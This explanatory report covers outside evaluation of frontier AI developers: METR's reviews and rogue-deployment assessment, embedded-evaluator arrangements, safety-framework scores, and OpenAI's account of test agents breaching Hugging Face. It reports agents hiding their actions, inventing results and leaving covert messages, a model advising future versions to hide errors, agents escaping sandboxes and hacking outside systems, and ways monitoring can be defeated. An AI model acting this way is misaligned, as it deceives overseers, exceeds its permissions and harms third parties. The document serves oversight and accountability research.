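In May, METR was more critical of a different document, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release, including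 METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. This was the more important criticism, because by November METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with people still doing much of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with that estimate, covers the company's next report, from August. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it judged that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research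 group says*.

METR repeatedly endorsed Anthropic's conclusion, and it was probably right to do so for the models it examined. Its detailed criticisms make it less likely that it was too friendly. The problem is that its endorsement depended less and less on Anthropic's own evidence. In 2025 METR thought that evidence was enough to support the conclusion. In March it relied partly on the model's record in public use, and in May the outside evidence was decisive.

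### An assessment of companies, not models

Each of those reviews started from an argument Anthropic wrote. In February 2026, METR began an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that started from METR's own question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents these companies were using internally, whether or not they planned to release them.

METR had good reason to study companies instead of individual models. Assessors usually examine a model when its developer is about to release it, but by then employees may have used it for weeks or months, with access to code and servers that customers never touch. The danger also depends on which permissions staff give the model and how closely they monitor it, so the same model could be fairly safe at one company and much less so at another. An assessment of the whole company can also follow a fixed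 schedule, however often its models change. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) already described plans for regular assessments of each company as a whole, which METR would combine into a public judgement about the industry.

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR published its public report on 19 May. The companies saw a draft a week earlier but had no right to approve it, which made the report more independent than some earlier METR evaluations that had needed companies' approval.

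METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working on its own without any person's knowledge or permission. It also wanted to know how hard such a deployment would be to shut down. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up training code overnight, and the agent also starts copies of itself on idle servers, which keep working after the engineer has the finished code. That would be a small rogue deployment, and it would end when someone noticed the unexplained computing use and shut down the servers. A robust one would have to hide its computing use from people actively looking for it, and survive the company cancelling its passwords and cutting off its machines.

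### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organized its evidence around three things the agents would need for a rogue deployment: the means to start one, a motive to attempt it, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. If any one of these is clearly missing, the other two matter much less.

To judge the means, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others, information about how the companies used agents, and eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. The MirrorCode benchmark, for example, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could do this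 for some programs that would take a person weeks. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

Those weaknesses are reassuring because a lasting rogue deployment depends on these skills, but the same skills are also the hardest to test. When an agent finds a flaw in a program, both the agent and the tester can check at once whether the attack works. Nobody can check a plan for staying hidden for six months that quickly, so an improvement in such planning could go unnoticed for longer.

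To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cheating it saw in its own tests. It sorted them by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and by what it had done to avoid detection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the agent had done. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to use a particular piece of software. It ignored the instruction and inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

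METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. A rogue deployment in early 2026 was therefore more likely to come from an agent trying to finish a job, for example by taking extra computing power without permission, than from one seeking control. Such an agent would probably have little reason to keep the deployment going once the job was done, though METR's evidence can't establish that.

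The 44 incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because METR didn't have the total number of tasks and a company that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. METR rightly used the incidents to show what agents would do under pressure, and gave them more weight than tests designed to measure a model's tendencies. It also considered the incentives that the companies' training had created, and the absence of some kinds of evidence that it would have expected if the models were more dangerous.

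The most important finding on opportunity was that the models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. From information the companies provided about the models' designs, METR concluded that none of the four companies' best models could reason through many steps without a chain of thought. METR also tested performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks. A monitor that reads the chain of thought was therefore likely to see an elaborate plan as the agent made it. The companies' own monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many cases of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring found that a person could defeat it with modest effort, but that this would be very hard for current models.

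Part of this evidence is the companies' own statement to METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. That statement does not rule out accidental training pressure, and Anthropic had been mistaken about a closely related point only months earlier, in the sabotage pilot. The finding about model design was also limited to the models of March. Astra's looped design arrived in September, so a second assessment could not assume the finding still held.

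METR judged overall that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially in the following months as the agents became more capable.

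"Plausibly" is a weak word, and METR did not claim that any rogue deployment had happened. But the finding offers limited comfort because it rests mostly on the agents' lack of skill. METR found signs of a motive, at least for overreach during a task, and some opportunity. The same kind of argument failed for Astra on cyberattacks, and companies can't preserve it because they are spending heavily to make their agents more skilled. They can address opportunity and motive through better monitoring and training. METR's conclusion also assumes that somebody has become suspicious enough to start the "active investigation" it mentions.

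### The limits that METR admitted

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it approved its non-public information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with embarrassing information would have had the most reason to withdraw, and if one did, the remaining evidence would make the industry look safer than it was.

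The companies could also redact or anonymise their own information. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. It reports that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions, but some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR depends on good working relations with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings, and there is no sign that it softened the main one. But the lack of comparisons is a serious loss. Readers learn that the quality of monitoring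 varied but not whose was worst, so neither customers nor the public can press the company that most needs to improve.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones

Assessors can avoid some of these compromises by testing models from the outside. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and then applied it to a range of leading models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The laboratory set a yellow line and a red line for each risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be released routinely with continued monitoring. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment.

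None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, although some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at influencing people. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons, and it wanted more detailed study before making a stronger claim. An updated edition in February 2026 used harder tests and tried out safeguards, but it covered only five of the original seven risks, leaving out biological and chemical weapons and collusion between AI systems.

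The two methods have nearly opposite strengths. The laboratory could compare many developers' models on the same tests and didn't need to protect a relationship with each developer. Its three colours are also easier for a government to act on than a word like "plausibly". But outside testers can't examine unreleased models or see how a company monitors its agents, so they would have missed most of what METR found about internal use. A green result also goes out of date quickly. About 14 months after the laboratory found no model above its yellow line for cyberattacks, OpenAI placed Astra at its own Critical level. The two thresholds differ, but a government still relying on the 2025 colours would have had badly outdated information.

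### Cost and repetition

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Its *Featured Research* page listed no second Frontier Risk Report on 23 October, and none appears to have been published by early December. METR may still be working on one, but it spent much of the autumn studying Anthropic's research speed. That study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), goes deeper than the pilot but covers only one question at one company.

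That study gives the best indication of how much work an assessment takes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. The same effort at four companies would take about 110 person-weeks, a little over two years of one person's time. The cost of the Frontier Risk Report itself does not appear to be public, but when METR was raising money for 2026, it estimated that its whole risk assessment programme could make good use of about $5 million. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to be what prevents regular assessments of the largest developers.

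Assessments also need skilled people, who are scarce. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of about 15 interviews and of frequent meetings with two Anthropic researchers, who spent substantial time collecting and analyzing data for the study. METR believed these two were the company's best-informed people on the subject. A company can spare such people for one assessor but would struggle to do so for five. The effort was worthwhile because it gave METR's team information they could not have learned from public evidence. thezvi reports that they had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

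Speed is a harder problem. METR published its four-company findings nine weeks after the window closed. Its review of Anthropic's August report came out sixteen weeks after mid-July, the date its judgement of the models applied to. METR itself expected robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so some of its conclusions could be out of date by publication. That delay is acceptable for informing the public about the state of the industry, but not for a company deciding whether to give an agent more access next week. The company would need assessors already working inside it, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September.

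Some of the terms improved in later assessments, but Anthropic also redacted more. In November METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had removed only five passages from its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and METR thought that disclosing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. In November the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.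 He is probably right about some of it, but this doesn't explain why a regulator, or a second assessor bound to secrecy, shouldn't see the details.

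## What access and independence do outside evaluators need?

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its employees. Dario Amodei proposed them in an essay on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR such access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, on narrower terms that several researchers see as a retreat from Altman's promise.

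### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside evaluators have mostly had only a short time to test a nearly finished model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release. Across the industry, some evaluators have had more than 20 working days, others less than a week, and others no access until the model was public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) says such tests can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a released model for cyberattacks. But they come too late for harms that begin during training or while staff are using the model.

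Internal models can be riskier than released ones, partly because, as Apollo Research notes, they may run with weaker safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in July 2026, both involving unreleased models. One was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, a model that OpenAI had told to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Testing the models in the week before release would have been too late to prevent either incident.

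Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also argues that assessing models during training could help catch "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Testers can catch a scheming model if it misjudges when to misbehave, or if they understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. By the end of training, the model may be too careful and its reasoning too hard to read for either to happen. Earlier on, the tendency may show before the model has learned to hide it, and later training may remove the visible signs without removing the goal.

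OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and nobody has yet caught a full example to study. It also plans to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in creating demand for them. But assessments during training are worth doing even if Apollo's argument has only a modest chance of being right, because evaluators can work while training continues, whereas testing the final version can delay a release.

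### What each level of access can show

Suppose a model starts to hide its mistakes in the third week of training and seems honest by the sixth. Evaluators who test only the finished model will report that it is honest. If they can also test checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, they will see the dishonesty rise and fall, but they won't know why.

Outside evaluators need the training data and records of how graders scored the model's attempts to find out why a model hides its mistakes. One broken grader that rewarded hidden mistakes would be fairly easy to fix, but a slight reward for hiding them across hundreds of kinds of task would be much harder to remove. Apollo worries that company staff will have an incentive to settle on the explanation that is easier to act on.

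Evaluators also need to know what staff noticed and how they responded. If staff fixed the grader and reran the affected part of training, the model's later honesty is good news. But if they added examples of nicer-looking reasoning, the model may still be doing the same thing without writing it down. Apollo argues that doing this often enough is hard to distinguish from training against the chain of thought.

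If a developer runs a fixed set of tests for outside evaluators and sends back the results, the evaluators can't follow up on anything odd, and the developer gets to see the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a test meant to be new to the model loses its value if the developer can train on it.

Apollo divides developers' secrets into two kinds. Some, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, so evaluators can study them on the developer's computers, with limits on how much they can copy out. Others, such as details of an algorithm, fit into a few sentences. An evaluator can't unlearn these, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

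*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, from which an assessor can conclude little more than that the company's claims fit the evidence it supplied. The two middle levels reduce how much the assessor has to take on trust. The highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company, and only at this level could an assessor say that the company would have had great difficulty hiding a serious problem. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report was near the bottom of this range, since METR had to take much of what Anthropic told it on trust. Embedding evaluators should allow stronger conclusions, but neither company's arrangement comes close to the top level.

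### The two arrangements

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* report Anthropic's terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi quote the announcements by OpenAI and its assessors.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
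|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six Apollo researchers | Unclear |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | METR's first phase covers one training run; otherwise unclear |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Depends on the task; for METR, checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and monitoring records |
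| Questions | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Four claims about whether models could subvert their developer undetected | METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: faults that show in a model's internal workings |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports; Apollo must confirm what employees tell it before publishing | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
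| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge in public | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information |
| Payment | METR takes none for its risk assessments | Unclear | None for METR's risk assessments; otherwise unclear |

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of terms for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic has said it may move SecureBio up after its current review.

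Even METR lacks full access to model architecture, which could become important. NDTV reports that architecture is off limits, although CNA mentions only redactions of "certain model architecture details", so METR may see some of it. If Anthropic adopted a looped design like Astra's, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, METR would have to infer the change from the model's behaviour unless the company disclosed it.

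### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, before either company had signed, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions, and neither company clearly meets all of them.

First, evaluators need to be independent. No AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. METR meets this standard. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and tokens (the units in which they measure model use). METR still depends on the companies' goodwill, because they can refuse it access to their next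 models.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consultancy, fails the first condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture may do careful work, but a critical report could damage a commercial relationship much larger than the evaluation.

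Goodfire's findings at OpenAI should count for less as an outside check because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults, which thezvi compares to contract work. However, thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which suggests that it values its independence.

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the second condition, which requires several organisations with different expertise across a range of risks. OpenAI has four, while Anthropic has only one with full access. However, OpenAI's four all work on alignment and safeguards in this first phase, and none is assigned to assess biological weapons, which SecureBio does at Anthropic.

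The third condition is openness. Evaluators should be able to describe their access, speak directly to the company's board, and publish after a time-limited redaction process. METR can tell readers what kinds of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removals, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Neither developer appears to have promised evaluators direct access to its board.

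The fourth condition is protection from retaliation through lawsuits or the loss of funding. METR's experience is mildly encouraging. In May it published its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not support the company's conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than it gave any other evaluator. But that was Anthropic's choice, and neither company appears to have given evaluators a legal guarantee.

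Under the fifth condition, evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged staff who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close to meeting this condition, but it withholds its architecture, which the exception doesn't cover. OpenAI falls well short. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted a place in OpenAI's narrower scheme. Evaluators evidently have little power to insist on their own conditions while companies can choose whom to admit.

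### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

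OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI for formal statements about things they learned informally. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, but thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

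The narrow scope is easier to defend than the restrictions on talking to staff. Apollo can examine four precise claims properly in four months, and might achieve less if it tried to look at everything. But it needs to interview staff whom OpenAI did not choose. An approved list makes interviews a much weaker check on the company's answers, because an employee who knows about a problem may not be on it.

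The rule about formal statements also limits what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If the logs are unclear and OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish what employees say when the records don't confirm it.

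Staff may also be less willing to talk after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating in writing what employees may tell an assessor without permission.

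thezvi welcomes the programme and still concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. OpenAI brought in credible organisations and gave them material that outsiders rarely see, but an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access.

### How far the bank examiner analogy goes

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is useful in some respects because embedded evaluators, like bank examiners, see confidential records and can follow decisions over months instead of receiving a prepared file at the end. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

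The main difference between US bank examiners and METR is legal power. Bank examiners work for public agencies that can demand a bank's records, question its officers under oath, order it to stop unsafe practices and fine it. A bank can't choose a friendlier examiner or end the examination. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if it found an unacceptable risk, it could publish the finding but could not stop a training run. Being able to publish is an advantage over bank examiners, who must generally keep their findings about a particular bank confidential. Publicity puts pressure on a company, but it does little to stop an immediate danger.

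Team size is another difference. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that large banks have teams of resident examiners and rotate their staff, while six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

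Krell is right about a full audit, but six people can answer a few questions well. METR's autumn study of Anthropic's research speed took about 27.5 person-weeks for one question. If Apollo's six researchers all work full time for four months, they will have about 104 person-weeks for four claims, or 26 for each. At 27.5 person-weeks per study, METR's six could complete about 11 a year if they did nothing else. They would still have to leave a lot unexamined, and they should list what they didn't examine.

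Working inside a company can also threaten evaluators' independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, on auditors who get a desk and a badge, join the Friday drinks and come to see the staff as friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this a recipe for "cultural capture". Banks face the same problem, and rotating evaluators would help in both cases. But few people can do this work at AI companies, and each replacement needs time to learn how the company operates. An easier precaution would be to have the evaluators' colleagues who have never worked inside the company review the draft findings.

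### When access becomes evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. Listing the systems an evaluation team could open does not establish anything about risk. Chiodo goes further and argues that auditors given a million documents can get no more done than auditors given none. He thinks they need people more than data, which makes OpenAI's approved list look worse.

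Some of METR's best criticism required little inside access. In May, it objected to the design of Anthropic's staff survey, which a careful outsider could judge from a description. But nobody could have learned from a published report that training had put pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, because Anthropic itself had the facts wrong at first. Access is therefore most valuable for checking assumptions a company doesn't know it has made.

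Even full access can't make up for weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very hard to know whether results mean much outside the settings testers tried. In the same report, Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, warns that results vary more as testers move from a single model to groups of agents working together.

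Working inside the company could distort some tests. In August, Transluce found that frontier models behave differently on the same task depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI laboratories more cautiously. The reasoning of older models sometimes referred to the user's identity, but that of newer models no longer does. An evaluator using a company laptop and account may therefore get more cautious answers than customers do. Evaluators can partly correct for this by repeating a test under several identities, including an ordinary customer's.

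Chiodo would also sample what models do when nothing indicates that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems. Evaluators need both random samples, to see how often known problems occur in real work, and designed tests, to look for problems that have not occurred yet.

METR has better access than Apollo Research, but Apollo has a better starting point for turning access into evidence. Apollo wants embedded evaluations to test stated claims and report on them publicly. It announced four claims in November, and anyone can compare its eventual reports with them. METR's task at Anthropic is much broader, so it is free to investigate surprises but can more easily miss a question that nobody asked. Its reports will be more convincing if they name the claims METR tested and the results that would have counted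 against them.

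## How have the frameworks done against expert criteria and in real incidents?

Two outside assessments of AI companies' safety practices ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but gave both low marks. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The frameworks behind those marks mostly covered training and releasing models, with much less on what might go wrong while staff were testing them.

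### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, if the company doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

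Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest scorer, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
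| Safeguards ("risk treatment") | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

Governance should be the easiest area to improve. Appointing a senior risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science, yet the median score for having a risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Analysis is harder to improve because there are fewer examples to copy. No company stated its risk tolerance in terms of both probability and severity, and none set a proper numerical target for its safeguards, such as a limit on how often users can get around them.

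Two of the other low scores became more important in 2026. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed. The median score was 6% for "assurance processes", the measures meant to show that a model will stay under its developer's control. Most companies that covered these measures described research they hoped to do.

The scores are low partly because of the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Few young industries would do well against criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, which also devised the framework they used as the standard and helped G42, an Emirati company, write the document that came third with 24%. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. The order in the middle of the table means little. Meta finished one point ahead of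 Google DeepMind, but another project, AI Lab Watch, used a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also looks beyond the frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of experts grades nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks. The July edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic was just short of a B-, which is worth 2.7 on the index's grade-point scale.

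The index's best grade for safety frameworks was a B-. For "existential safety", which concerns the most extreme risks, the best grade was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. SaferAI's percentages aren't comparable with the index's letter grades, but both show that companies are weakest where the potential harm is greatest.

The two assessments also graded different versions of some policies. Stelling and colleagues gave 34% to Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still contained the pledge to pause. Anthropic had replaced that policy by the time of the July index. The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

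### What a grade can show about conduct

Grading a company's documents can show whether its promises are specific enough to break, but not whether the company keeps them. A company with short documents may be more careful than it looks. SaferAI's criteria also give credit for having a threshold, even if the company has set it too high to be useful.

xAI is the clearest example of the gap. In a draft framework, it set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released a model, Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. A grader who read only the final version would mark xAI down for vagueness, when the more serious problem was that a released model had passed a limit the company had itself proposed. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation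 results.

Broader assessments have a similar blind spot. The Future of Life Institute's index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI ran a broader set of evaluations than before. Axios covered the index on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. Running many evaluations is good practice, and the panel graded OpenAI on how much it tested its models. But the danger came from how OpenAI ran the tests, which outsiders couldn't see.

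### The July breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well several models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

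Some tasks in the evaluation may have had no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Many had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

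The dates in this table come from OpenAI's account and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving each other messages, then reached the internet | A team noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared internal service | Staff traced an alert to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
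| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, fixed the known flaws and restarted the evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on the 19th led OpenAI to the breach on the 20th, and it told the public on the 21st |

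Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the attackers.

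OpenAI took 11 days to detect a problem after the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, but only one day to disclose the breach after making the connection. The detection was slow even by the standards of OpenAI's own safeguards. The company already had automated monitors reading models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations.

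There seems to be no good reason for that omission, apart from cost. Unlike refusals, a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning doesn't lower the model's score, so the testers could have left it on. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

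On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, correctly traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the internal service as a message board, but they let the run continue. The mistake is understandable, since a hacking test is bound to set off hacking alerts. But the leaders who handled the more serious alert of 5 July didn't realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

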